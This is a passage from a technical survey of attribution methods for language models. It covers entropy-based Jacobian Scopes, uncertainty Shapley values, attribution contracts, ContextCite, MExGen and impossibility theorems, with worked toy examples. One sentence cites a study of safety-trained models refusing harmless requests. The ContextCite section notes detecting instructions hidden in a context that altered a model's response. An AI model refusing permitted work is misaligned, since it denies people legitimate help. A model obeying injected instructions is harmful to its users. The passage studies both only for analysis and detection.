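where E is the average weighted by the token probabilities. The derivative of log Z with respect to β is E[ẑ], and the derivative of E[ẑ] is the variance of ẑ. Two terms cancel, which leaves

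dH/dβ = −β Var(ẑ)

Entropy therefore falls as the length grows. The factor −β Var(ẑ) is the same for every input token, so ranking tokens by their influence on the length also ranks them by their influence on entropy.

This holds only if ẑ, the relative shape of the logits, stays fixed. But changing an input token usually changes the direction of y as well as its length. Suppose two output tokens have the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) in W. With y = (2, 0), their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, and the entropy is 0.37. Rotating y to (√2, √2) makes the tokens equally likely and raises the entropy to 0.69, but the length is still 2, so Temperature Scope does not count the change.

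The approximation seems unnecessary when entropy is the target. The exact gradient of entropy with respect to y is −Fy, so setting v = Fy would give each token's full first-order influence on entropy, still with one backward pass.

The toy network with wheels (a) and a roof (b) shows how much these choices can matter. Taking its three logits as the hidden state, the influences at a = b = 1 are:

| Quantity explained | Wheels | Roof |
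|---|---|---|
| Sports-car logit (Semantic Scope) | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Strongest direction of F (Fisher Scope) | 0.27 | 1.39 |
| All directions of F, square root of the weighted sum | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Length of y (Temperature Scope) | 2.53 | 0.63 |
| Entropy, exact gradient | 0.22 | 0.49 |

The rows have different scales, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. Fisher Scope gives the roof five times the influence of the wheels, but including all directions reduces the ratio to 1.6. The strongest direction mainly separates the two kinds of car, while the wheels mostly help to distinguish both from the third class. Temperature Scope gives the wheels four times the influence of the roof, although the roof has more than twice their effect on entropy. A network with three classes is weak evidence of how often this happens in a language model, but it shows that the fixed-shape condition matters.

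Temperature Scope has a clearer meaning when the model forecasts numbers. Suppose ẑ is a parabola in the number n, −b(n − μ)² + c, where μ is the most likely value. The prediction is then a bell curve with variance 1/(2βb). If b is fixed, a longer y makes the forecast narrower because it increases β.

Liu and colleagues gave LLaMA-3.2 sequences of two-digit numbers and found that its predictions for the next number formed a roughly bell-shaped distribution over about 20 values. Explaining only the logit of the true next value would ignore the other plausible values. When the sequence came from a chaotic system, Temperature Scope highlighted earlier stretches that resembled the most recent one, which fits the conjecture that models continue a sequence by copying its best-matching past pattern. When the sequence was a random walk, it mostly highlighted recent values, but also some earlier movements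 that resembled recent ones by chance.

### What the removal tests reward

Liu and colleagues tested the Scopes on six models and two datasets. LAMBADA contains story passages whose last word is hard to predict without the wider context. IWSLT2017 contains German passages from TED talks with English translations, and the models had to predict the translation's last word. For 1,000 passages from each dataset, they replaced the 5%, 10% and 20% most influential tokens with zeros and measured how much the log-probability of the correct word fell.

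The table gives the average fall on LAMBADA before the slash and on IWSLT2017 after it. A larger fall is better. For the established methods, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, the table shows the better of the two results on each dataset.

| Model | Established method | Semantic Scope | Fisher Scope | Temperature Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 1.28 / 1.04 | 1.30 / 1.06 | 1.32 / 1.08 | 1.32 / 1.09 |
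| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 1.12 / 0.77 | 1.16 / 0.78 | 1.17 / 0.80 | 1.17 / 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.72 / 1.36 | 1.68 / 1.24 | 1.77 / 1.38 | 1.86 / 1.38 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.39 / 1.12 | 1.34 / 1.01 | 1.41 / 1.15 | 1.55 / 1.20 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 1.56 / 1.36 | 1.64 / 1.30 | 1.67 / 1.39 | 1.66 / 1.29 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 1.70 / 1.34 | 1.78 / 1.06 | 1.81 / 1.20 | 1.78 / 0.99 |

In each of the 12 settings, the better of Fisher and Temperature Scope was compared, passage by passage, with the better of the established methods. The Scope did significantly better in 10 settings, though the gains were modest, at about 3–12% of the established method's score. On IWSLT2017, the comparison was inconclusive for Qwen2.5 1.5B, and Integrated Gradients did better for Gemma-3 4B.

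When Liu and colleagues replaced tokens with padding instead of zeros, a Scope had the best or joint best average in all 12 settings, so Integrated Gradients' win depended on how they removed tokens. But on the smaller Gemma model, the methods barely differed with padding.

The result is surprising because the test measures the probability of the correct word, and Fisher and Temperature Scope never use that word. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tokens that move the whole distribution are the same ones its likely predictions depend on. A simpler explanation may be that all the methods that did use the correct word explained its logit, although the test measures its log-probability. One could explain the log-probability by taking the word's row of W minus the probability-weighted average of the rows, which takes one backward pass. Without a comparison with this method, the results may reflect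 the weakness of single logits more than the strength of explaining the whole distribution.

The established methods also differ from the Scopes in more than the target. Semantic and Fisher Scope differ only in v, so comparing them isolates its effect. On LAMBADA, Semantic Scope achieves about three quarters of Fisher Scope's gain over gradient × input for both Gemma models, so the change of target accounts for only about a quarter of that gain. For the Qwen models, Semantic Scope does worse than gradient × input, so the change of target explains Fisher Scope's improvement.

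More importantly, the test measures only one word's probability, while Fisher and Temperature Scope are meant to explain the whole distribution and its confidence. To test that, one would remove the highly ranked tokens and measure the KL divergence or the change in entropy. This matters for the decision to keep only one direction of F. On LAMBADA with LLaMA-3.2 1B, the first direction accounts for about 37% of the total sensitivity and the first ten for about 65%. Using up to 256 directions barely improved the removal test results, but that test could easily miss what the other directions contribute to the rest of the distribution.

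The scores also have no sign, so a phrase that settles an ambiguity can get the same score as one that creates it. Liu and colleagues used lengths for the established methods too, although Integrated Gradients and gradient × input normally give signed credit. Since a length measures the largest effect that a small change could have, the scores don't add up to the prediction's confidence. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of why safety-trained models refuse harmless requests, instead replaces one token's embedding at a time and recomputes the next-token distribution. The resulting change in entropy has a sign, but each token requires its own forward pass.

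### Shapley values for uncertainty

Shapley values have signs and add up to a definite total, so they avoid both problems. They also compare a feature's presence with its absence, so a zero gradient at the original input doesn't matter.

*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) starts with an example in which X and Z are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The outcome Y follows a normal distribution with mean X and standard deviation Z. Standard Shapley values explain the expected outcome, so X gets all the credit and Z gets none, even though Z alone determines how uncertain the prediction is.

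To fix this, they change the quantity of interest. In the version they use for their experiments, the value of a set of features is the average entropy of the prediction when those features keep their actual values and the others vary. The Shapley values then add up to the entropy of this prediction minus the average entropy over all predictions.

In the example, the entropy is log Z plus a constant, and log Z averages −1. The credit for Z is therefore log Z + 1, which is −1.30 when Z is 0.1 and +0.89 when Z is 0.9, and the credit for X is 0. A negative value means the feature makes this prediction more certain than average.

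Watson and colleagues tested this on simulated data in which five features determined the mean of the outcome and five others its variance. Each group's values were close to zero for the quantity it did not determine. In another test, they added noise to one feature in each of four datasets, and that feature received a lot of credit for the uncertainty. The source of the uncertainty is known in these tests, so they are better evidence than the paper's text and image examples, such as a film review containing "This is not Great Cinema but I was most entertained".

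With an ensemble, the same approach can separate uncertainty due to noise in the data from uncertainty due to the model, which appears as disagreement between the ensemble's members. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2024) explains model uncertainty with less computation by attributing each member's prediction separately, then computing how the attributions vary and covary across the ensemble.

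Suppose two features contribute 3 and −2 to one network's prediction, and 1 and 0 to another's. Both networks predict 1, so the ensemble has no variance to explain. Each feature's contribution has a variance of 1, but the covariance between them is −1, so the four entries of the covariance matrix add up to 0. Bley and colleagues propose two ways to summarize this matrix. One uses only the variances, and would attribute uncertainty to both features even though the networks make the same prediction. The other adds each feature's variance to its covariance with the other feature, which gives both features 0.

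### Which outcome would change?

Entropy doesn't depend on which outcome has which probability. If a feature changes the probabilities of "cat" and "dog" from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9, the prediction reverses but the entropy stays the same.

In *Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values*, Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024) treat the model's output as a random draw from its predicted distribution, and compare draws made with and without a feature. This gives a table of the probabilities that the feature changes the outcome from dog to cat, from cat to dog, and so on, averaged over sets of other features as in a Shapley value.

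Both draws have to use the same random noise. Otherwise, a feature with no effect on a 50% prediction would seem to change the outcome half the time. With two classes and shared noise, a feature that raises a probability from 0.3 to 0.7 changes the outcome in 40% of draws.

Averaging these changes gives the ordinary Shapley values, but the full table also shows effects that cancel in the average. Suppose a model outputs 1 if exactly one of two features is present, and 0 otherwise. Adding a feature changes the output from 0 to 1 if the other feature is absent, and from 1 to 0 if the other is present. The added feature's ordinary Shapley value is 0, even though adding it always changes the output. For a simple classifier of iris flowers, Franceschi and colleagues found that the two approaches ranked the features differently for about 80% of the training examples.

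Readers can also use the table to answer contrastive questions without a separate explanation for each pair of classes. For a photograph that a network classified as an Egyptian cat, the ears and tail were most responsible for the change from "fox squirrel" and a paw for the change from "plastic bag".

To test for gender stereotypes, Franceschi and colleagues changed "He works as a" to "She works as a", along with a rephrased version, and compared GPT-2's predictions over a limited list of words. The overall probability that the predicted word changed was 0.80, including 0.29 for a change from "pilot" to "nurse". In the larger GPT-2 XL, the overall probability was 0.46.

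With three or more outcomes, these probabilities can depend on how the two draws share their noise, although Franceschi and colleagues state that any exact way of generating the outcomes gives the same values. For example, suppose the probabilities change from (0.5, 0.5, 0) to (0, 0.5, 0.5). If one random number between 0 and 1 selects the outcome in numerical order, every draw changes, with 1 becoming 2 and 2 becoming 3. Their method instead adds a separate random number to each outcome's logit, and then only two thirds of the draws change. The 0.29 for "pilot" to "nurse" therefore depends partly on the chosen noise, not only on GPT-2.

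### Forecasts with several parts

Later work applies Shapley values to other descriptions of uncertainty. For example, *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (2025) explains conformal prediction intervals, ranges built to contain the true value with a chosen frequency. The problem is harder when a model predicts several related values, such as the temperature at noon and at 1 p.m.

*Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) proves that any method satisfying the usual Shapley axioms must treat each output separately, so a feature that affects only how the outputs depend on each other gets no credit. Suppose a feature raises the correlation between the two temperatures from 0 to 0.92 without changing the uncertainty of either one. If the temperatures are jointly normal, their joint entropy falls by 0.94, but their separate entropies don't change.

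Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, define three targets for such forecasts: the entropy of each value separately, the entropy of each value given the earlier ones, and the entropy of all the values together. Because

H(Y₁, …, Y_T) = Σₜ H(Yₜ | Y₁, …, Yₜ₋₁),

a feature's credits for the second target add up to its credit for the third. The sum of its credits for the first target minus its credit for the third shows how it affects the dependence between the values.

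In a model of bike rentals over eight periods of a day, the 6 a.m. temperature on one weekend day lowered the uncertainty of the whole forecast but made the periods much more dependent on each other. Koenen and colleagues also compared two models that forecast electricity use with similar accuracy. Effects on dependence made up a much larger share of the credit in Chronos, a general-purpose forecasting model, than in DeepAR, which they trained for the task. The exact share for Chronos is uncertain because the two ways of estimating it disagreed substantially, but both estimates were well above DeepAR's.

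## Explaining a generated answer of many tokens

A language model's answer, like a forecast for several periods, has many parts. But the model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes an input to the predictions that follow. For a prompt x and an answer y₁, …, y_T,

p(y₁, …, y_T | x) = Πₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

"The output" can therefore mean one factor of this product or the whole product. The earlier tokens can count as causes of yₜ or as part of the answer that needs explaining. An image classifier doesn't have this ambiguity, because it doesn't take its own scores as inputs.

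When a model samples its tokens at random, the analyst also has to choose which answer to explain. In some of the experiments in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers ran each prompt 500 times and explained the most frequent answer.

### One translation under three contracts

Nguyen proposes stating five choices with every attribution for a generative model. Together they form what the paper calls an Attribution Contract:

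- the score, such as a logit or a log-probability
- what stays fixed
- the output, such as one token or a whole sentence
- the process by which the model generates the output
- the features eligible for credit

The score and the output together specify the quantity of interest. A fixed token keeps its actual value in the input, but the method doesn't vary it or assign it credit.

Nguyen applies Integrated Gradients to the translation of "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir" under three contracts:

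| Quantity of interest | Fixed | Eligible | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of "noir" | Nothing | Prompt and "Le chien est" | Which earlier words helped predict "noir"? |
| Score of "noir" | "Le chien est" | Prompt | Which English words account for "noir", given the French so far? |
| Log-probability of the whole French sentence | The French sentence | Prompt | Which English words account for the translation? |

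As described earlier, most of the credit for "noir" goes to "Le chien est" under the first contract and to "black" under the second. The third contract should also give "dog" credit, because "chien" is part of the target.

The log-probability of the sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words. With the French words fixed, a prompt token's credit for the sentence is therefore, by linearity, the sum of its credits for the separate words. For longer targets, *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) similarly adds up the scores for each target token. The sum can hide opposing effects. If a prompt token raises the log-probability of one word by 2 and lowers that of another by 2, its credit for the sentence is zero.

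### Credit for the model's own words

Suppose a model summarizes a document and includes a fact that isn't in it. Someone runs an attribution method on the invented word, with both the document and the summary so far eligible for credit, and most of the credit goes to the summary. The result shows which words helped predict the invented one, and the words just before it usually help a lot, so the document may still have contributed to the error. Nguyen calls concluding otherwise the self-attribution fallacy. To find out whether a misleading passage in the document contributed, one has to fix the summary so far and make only the document eligible.

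To measure how much credit a model's own words receive, Nguyen had OLMoE-1B-7B, an open language model, answer 120 questions from the Natural Questions dataset in up to 16 tokens each. Nguyen then used Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of all-zero embeddings, to explain the logit of each generated token. Ignoring signs, the tokens the model had already generated received 29% of the credit on average, the question 25%, and the system prompt 10%. The remaining 36% went to tokens that mark the format of the conversation, much of it to the opening token, which carries no content.

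The 29% figure is specific to short answers. The share would probably be higher for longer texts, because the first token of an answer has no earlier answer tokens to receive credit.

Fixing the earlier answer tokens also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.63 and shared, on average, 56% of their top five tokens. The ranking changed even though the prompt tokens were eligible both times, because fixing a token also changes the baseline. Suppose the score is x₁y + 0.75x₂, where x₁ and x₂ belong to the prompt and y to the earlier answer, and all three rise from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients splits the credit for the product equally between x₁ and y, so x₁ gets 0.5 and x₂ gets 0.75. With y fixed at 1, x₁ gets 1 and ranks above x₂. A plain gradient would rank x₁ first in both cases.

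Fixing the model's earlier words has a drawback too. Suppose a model solves a problem by writing "3 × 4 = 12, so the answer is 12". If everything before the last "12" is fixed, the model can copy the number from its own working, so the 3 and 4 in the problem may get almost no credit for the answer. Nguyen notes that the credits then add up to the prompt's contribution given the earlier words, not to its total effect.

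One solution is to explain the whole response, so that the numbers in the problem get credit for the first "12". *DeltaTrace* (2026) allows this by comparing a stored response's score under the original prompt with its score under a prompt with masked tokens, then dividing the difference into signed contributions that sum to it. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) instead proposes deliberately letting the model's written reasoning receive credit, to help readers find which parts of it led to a short final answer.

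Another solution is to trace credit through the generated text. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) connects generated tokens in a graph, and *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that take both images and text, uses a table of direct contributions from each token to every later one. Suppose a number in the problem has a direct weight of 0.1 on the answer. It also has a weight of 0.6 on a reasoning token, which has a weight of 0.5 on the answer. Multiplying the weights along the indirect route and adding the direct weight gives 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4, four times the direct weight.

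### Why log-probability and probability disagree

In another part of the experiment, Nguyen changed only the score and compared the rankings of the prompt tokens.

| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 60% |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 54% |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 43% |

The last row is the most surprising, because at any single input the two gradients differ only by the factor p and rank the tokens identically. But Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path, and p changes along the way:

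IGᵢ(p) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ p(α) × (∂log p/∂xᵢ) dα

The factor p(α) appears for the probability but not for the log-probability. The probability therefore gives most weight to the part of the path where the token is already likely, while the log-probability counts every part equally.

Suppose one prompt token accounts for all the change in the first half of the path, where the log-probability rises from −10 to −2, and another accounts for all the change in the second half, where it rises from −2 to −0.1. Their credits for the log-probability are 8 and 1.9. The probability rises from almost 0 to 0.14 in the first half and from 0.14 to 0.90 in the second, so their credits for the probability are 0.14 and 0.77. The ranking of the two tokens reverses, although both targets describe the same prediction.

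Nguyen concludes that even a transformation that preserves the order of the outputs can change the ranking of the input tokens. This is true for path methods but not for plain gradients. Comparing the rankings from plain gradients of log-probability and probability would have been a useful check, since any mismatch would be numerical error. Such error may explain part of the disagreement in the table, since Integrated Gradients was inaccurate on this model.

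### Completeness and expert routing

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a router sends every token to a few of many small networks, called experts, and the layer combines their results. As Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the actual input, the router can switch to different experts. The score may then jump, and the derivatives along the path don't include that change.

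A function that equals x below 0.5 and x + 1 from 0.5 onward rises by 2 between 0 and 1. Its derivative is 1 everywhere except at the jump, so Integrated Gradients assigns a credit of only 1, which is half of the change. Using more steps won't recover the rest.

Nguyen measured the residual on 60 of the questions, as a percentage of the actual change in the score. The residual is the gap between that change and the sum of the credits. In one version the router selected experts again at every step, while the other kept the experts selected for the actual input and varied only their weights.

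| Steps on the path | Median residual, experts chosen again | Median residual, experts fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 121% | 37% |
| 200 | 47% | 17% |

With 200 steps, fixing the experts reduced the residual for 57 of the 60 questions. Pilot tests on two other mixture-of-experts models had similar results. But the 17% residual is well above the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues usually achieved, so routing isn't the only cause of the error.

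Fixing the experts also changes what the credits explain. In the example with the jump, keeping the choice made at x = 1 turns the function into x + 1 everywhere. The function then rises by only 1 between 0 and 1, and Integrated Gradients accounts for the whole rise because the jump is no longer part of it. Credits computed with fixed experts likewise leave out how the prompt affected the choice of experts, as attribution graphs with fixed attention leave out why the model attended to a word.

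Nguyen also tested Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model, which starts with masked positions and fills them in over several steps. The test reused the model's original order for filling them in. The residual for the base version fell from 26% with 128 steps to 18% with 256. This fits the explanation that changing discrete choices cause the problem, but the two models also differ in size, design and training data.

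### A test that fits the explanation

According to Nguyen, a faithfulness test should change only the eligible features and measure the same score that the attributions explain. If the target is a whole answer, the test should alter the prompt and recompute the score of the original answer, because letting the model write a new answer would test a different quantity.

Many tests don't follow this rule, including the removal test for the Jacobian Scopes.

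For OLMoE, Nguyen removed tokens in order of their credit and measured how the score fell, then ran the reverse test by adding tokens back. The attribution order beat random orders for 91% of the generated tokens in the removal test and 78% in the addition test. Larger residuals were only weakly associated with worse results, with correlations of −0.26 and −0.22. An explanation can evidently fall far short of completeness and still rank tokens usefully.

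The test only requires a method to do better than a random order, so it is weak evidence for Nguyen's stronger claim that the rankings are correct. A method that simply favored the tokens closest to the prediction might also pass. Completeness still matters to anyone who wants to know how much a token contributed, not just where it ranks.

### The likelihood of the original answer

Someone who asks a model about a long document usually wants to know which sentences led to the answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, explain the probability that the model gives to its original response R as sentences disappear from the context C:

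f(v) = p(R | C with only the sentences selected by v, Q)

Q is the question, and v has a 1 for each sentence that stays and a 0 for each that goes. The method works as follows:

1. Generate a response with the full context and store it.
2. Remove a random set of sentences and compute the probability of the stored response. Repeat this with other random sets.
3. Convert each probability to log-odds.
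4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the log-odds from which sentences are present, using a form of regression that sets most weights to zero. The weights are the attributions.

The quantity to explain for a single statement is the probability of its tokens given the response up to that point. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the log-odds rather than the probability itself because a linear formula can predict values outside the range from 0 to 1. For long answers, log-odds differ little from log-probabilities. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.12. For a hundred such tokens it is 0.00003, and at that value the log-odds and the log-probability are almost identical.

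In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 random removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences. A linear formula works well in this situation because two sentences accounted for most of the answer, and the effect of removing both was roughly the sum of their separate effects.

The method did as well as or better than attention weights, gradients and text similarity in two tests, which used two models and three datasets of questions and news summaries. Both tests measured the probability of the original response. One removed the highest-scoring sentences, and the other checked whether the scores predicted the effect of removing random sets of sentences. These tests follow Nguyen's rule, but they can't show whether this probability is the right thing to explain.

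The applications are better evidence that the method is useful. When an instruction hidden in the context had changed the model's response, the method ranked that instruction first more than 95% of the time. Llama-3-8B was also better at judging whether its own answers were correct when it saw only the highest-ranked sentences instead of the whole context.

These scores identify what caused a response, which may differ from what supports it. If the model misreads a sentence and makes a false statement as a result, that sentence should get a high score even though it doesn't support the statement.

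The main weakness of this target is that it depends on the exact wording of the answer. Suppose a model answers "She was born in Houston" with probability 0.6 and "Her birthplace is Houston" with probability 0.3, and removing a sentence from the input changes these to 0.1 and 0.8. The model is just as likely as before to name Houston, but the log-probability of the original answer falls by 1.8. The removed sentence therefore gets a lot of credit, even though it affected only the phrasing.

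When an answer repeats a fact, the second mention's dependence on the source may not be visible in the likelihood. Once "Houston" is in the fixed part of the response, the model can copy it from there, so removing the source barely changes the probability of the second mention. This matters most when someone explains a later statement separately.

### Comparing the texts instead

Many commercial models return only text, so their users can't compute the likelihood of an answer. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, propose a method called MExGen for such cases. It removes parts of the input, lets the model write a new answer, and converts that answer into a number. They call the functions that do this scalarizers, and compare six:

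- Log Prob is the average log-probability of the original answer's tokens. It doesn't need a new answer, but it does need access to the model's logits.
- Sim is the similarity between the embeddings of the two answers.
- BERT is BERTScore, which matches the words of the two answers using another model's embeddings.
- BART measures how likely a separate language model is to write the original answer when given the new one.
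- SUMM does the same with a model trained to summarize.
- Log NLI is the log-odds, according to a separate model, that the new answer follows logically from the original.

To limit the number of model calls, MExGen scores whole sentences first and then divides only the most important ones into phrases or words. One of its algorithms, C-LIME, fits a linear formula like ContextCite's but removes only a few parts at a time.

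Comparing texts and computing a log-probability give substantially different explanations. For news summaries by a small model, rankings based on the five text measures had correlations of 0.68 to 0.95 with each other, but only 0.43 to 0.58 with the ranking based on log-probability. For question answering with another model, the correlations were 0.77 to 0.89 among the text measures and 0.44 to 0.47 with log-probability.

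In removal tests, each measure generally did best when the test used the same measure. Log-probability also did well when the test used a different measure, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend it whenever it is available. They found BERTScore to be the closest substitute when it is not.

MExGen with C-LIME also did better than PartitionSHAP, a method from the SHAP library, in seven of eight combinations of dataset and model. This result is fairly convincing because the two methods explained the same target in each comparison.

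The comparison with models' own explanations is less fair. The researchers asked two models to rank the parts of the input by importance. For Granite-3.3 on one set of news articles, MExGen scored 18.9 and the model's own ranking scored 9.5 when MExGen and the test both used log-probability. When both used BART, the scores were 15.4 and 12.4. MExGen optimized for the measure used in each test, whereas the model was only asked about importance in general terms, which may explain part of its disadvantage.

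In a user study of 88 machine learning practitioners, 57% thought that explanations using BERTScore, a text measure, better showed how the model had produced a summary, while 35% chose those using log-probability. When it came to preference, 64% favored the BERTScore explanations and 31% the log-probability ones. However, people can't observe a model's computation, so they may have preferred explanations that highlighted passages similar in meaning to the summary. Preferences also depend on presentation. *CafGa* (Boyle, 2025) describes a tool that lets users choose how to divide the text, and users found its explanations more useful than MExGen's.

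Text measures should handle paraphrases better than a likelihood does, but they can still give a correct answer a low score. In an illustration of MExGen, the original answer is "She was born and raised in Houston". Without the words "and raised" in the source, the model answers "She was born in Houston", and the similarity score falls from 1.0 to 0.4. The new answer is still correct if the question was only where she was born. A similarity score doesn't distinguish details that matter to the question from those that don't, so it might fall less when the city changes than when the sentence gets shorter.

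Logical entailment is better suited to paraphrases, but vague answers can pass the test. "She was born in America" follows from "She was born in Houston", so losing the city might not lower the score. An earlier version of the paper by Monteiro Paes and colleagues (2024) also allows checking entailment in both directions, which would detect this loss.

Comparing texts can also err in the opposite direction, by missing a change in the model's probabilities. If removing a sentence lowers the probability of "Houston" from 0.99 to 0.6, a model that always picks the most likely token still writes "Houston". Every text measure then gives the sentence zero credit, even though the likelihood falls.

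### What if the model already knows the answer?

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, studied another reason for low scores. A passage may state the right answer, but removing it has little effect because the model learned the same fact in training.

One study trained three models further on cybersecurity documents, then asked them multiple-choice questions with a context drawn partly from those documents. The extra training lowered the scores from ContextCite and two other methods based on the response's likelihood. It also changed which passages ranked highest. Agreement between the rankings before and after training was only 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

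Trinh and colleagues consider this a failure, since the passages still support the answer. But if the question is what caused the response, a lower score seems right, because the model depends less on the passage than it did before. Their criticism is stronger against people who treat a low score as proof that a passage is irrelevant. A model trained on unrelated documents would be a useful control, because any further training might change the rankings somewhat.

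They also propose judging attributions by whether the model still answers correctly. For Qwen3-32B, ContextCite predicted changes in likelihood much better than TracLLM did (0.90 against 0.67 on one dataset). But on a test of whether the highest-ranked passage was both sufficient and necessary for correct answers, TracLLM scored 0.46 and ContextCite 0.20. The two tests used different questions, so their results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the best method depends on the target.

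Explaining whether the answer is correct would solve the paraphrase problem if someone could reliably grade free text, since any wording of the right answer would count. But this requires a known answer and can't explain why a model gave a particular wrong answer. Like accuracy in activation patching, correctness also misses changes too small to make a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right.

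### Does naming the quantity escape the impossibility theorem?

Attributions may be uninformative even when the quantity is carefully chosen. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of methods can do no better than guessing at some common tasks. These include determining whether raising a feature slightly would raise or lower the output, and whether the output depends on the feature at all near the given input.

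The theorem covers methods with two properties. The first is completeness, where the baseline output can be an average over many baseline inputs. The second is a version of linearity for models that are sums of separate functions, one for each feature. It requires each feature to get the same credit it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

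The proof idea is simple. Consider a model that depends on one feature only. By these two properties, that feature's credit must be

φ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

If the model stays the same near x but changes further away, where the baseline is, the credit can take any value. Conversely, models that behave differently near x can have the same credit.

For example, let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. One model is f(x) = x. Another rises as 3x up to x = 0.5, then falls as 2 − x. Both equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so the feature's credit is 1 in both. Raising the feature slightly above 1 increases the first model's output and decreases the second's.

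In general, the theorem applies when someone uses the credit to choose between two hypotheses about the model's behavior near x. Each hypothesis has a lowest probability of being chosen across the models for which it is true. These two probabilities add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves. The theorem assumes that the possible models include enough piecewise linear functions, as neural networks of reasonable size do, and that the baseline extends beyond the neighborhood of x.

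The worst case may not be typical, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no better than guessing on images. The image tests used questions about single pixels, which are harder to answer and less useful than questions about objects.

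Specifying the quantity to explain doesn't avoid this result. The function f in the theorem can be a logit, a logit difference or the log-probability of a whole answer, and the proof applies if networks can produce enough different versions of that quantity. The example works the same way whether f is called a probability or a score.

Nguyen points out that the theorem doesn't apply to Integrated Gradients on OLMoE, because the method isn't complete there. This is correct, but the method is exempt only because its credits don't account for the whole change, and that failure adds no information about how the model behaves near the input. Fixing the experts brings the credits closer to completeness, so the theorem would apply to a more accurate calculation.

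It is better to ask a question that matches the comparison the method makes. The theorem concerns small changes near the input, while the credits depend on the distance to the baseline. With text, people often want to know what would happen if a sentence were missing. ContextCite compares the cases with and without the sentence, so there is no separate neighborhood in which the model could behave differently. The theorem's assumptions don't fit this case, and Nguyen's success with removing tokens doesn't contradict the theorem.

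Attributions can still mislead when parts of the input interact. If either of two sentences is enough for the answer, Shapley values give each sentence half of the credit, even though removing only one changes nothing. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a separate impossibility result for simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and argues for giving credit to groups of features instead of individual ones.

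Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then testing it directly by running the model on changed inputs. In one of their examples, a test of whether a model responds to small changes in ten features needs about 20,000 runs to detect a dependence at least 90% of the time without false alarms. But measuring how the chosen score changes when one sentence is removed takes only one more run.

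## Explaining a model's loss, by input features and by training documents

A loss measures a model's error, so computing it requires the correct answer, unlike a likelihood or a logit difference, which describes the model's output whether or not it is right. For a classifier or a language model, the loss is usually the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class or token.

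The same change in a prediction can lower or raise the loss, depending on the correct answer, so a feature's credit can change sign. In the toy network with a = b = 1, the roof raises the sports-car probability from 0.468 to 0.844. If the photograph shows a sports car, this lowers the loss from 0.76 to 0.17. If it shows a convertible with its hard top closed, the roof lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.468 to 0.114 and raises the loss from 0.76 to 2.17.

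### Dividing a model's accuracy among its features

Shapley values can divide the reduction in loss just as they divide a prediction. With a baseline of zero, the wheels get 0.29 whether the photograph shows a sports car or a convertible, because they lower the probability of the third class. The roof gets 0.64 for the sports car and −1.36 for the convertible. If 10% of such photographs show convertibles, the roof's average credit is 0.44. If more than 32% do, the average is negative, so the network would be relying on the roof too heavily.

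Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, apply this idea to a whole dataset. Their method, SAGE, first defines what a model f predicts when it has only the features in a set S. This is the average prediction over the possible values of the missing features, given the known ones:

f_S(x_S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

The value of the set is how much it reduces the expected loss ℓ, compared with always giving the average prediction f_∅:

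v(S) = E[ ℓ(f_∅, Y) ] − E[ ℓ(f_S(X_S), Y) ]

Here Y is the correct answer. The SAGE values are the Shapley values of v, so they add up to the model's total improvement over the average prediction. Because Shapley values are linear, each SAGE value is also the average of that feature's Shapley values for the loss on individual examples. *Explaining by Removing* lists the prediction, the loss on one example and the loss on the whole dataset as separate targets.

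A common shortcut is to explain many predictions and average the absolute credits. This measures how much a feature moves the predictions, which may have little to do with accuracy. Suppose the outcome is X, and a model with input features X and N predicts X + N, where N is noise. X and N are independent and have the same distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Both features move the predictions equally, so the shortcut ranks them equally. With squared error as the loss, SAGE gives X a credit of 1 and N a credit of −1. The credits correctly sum to 0, because this model is no more accurate than one that always predicts the mean.

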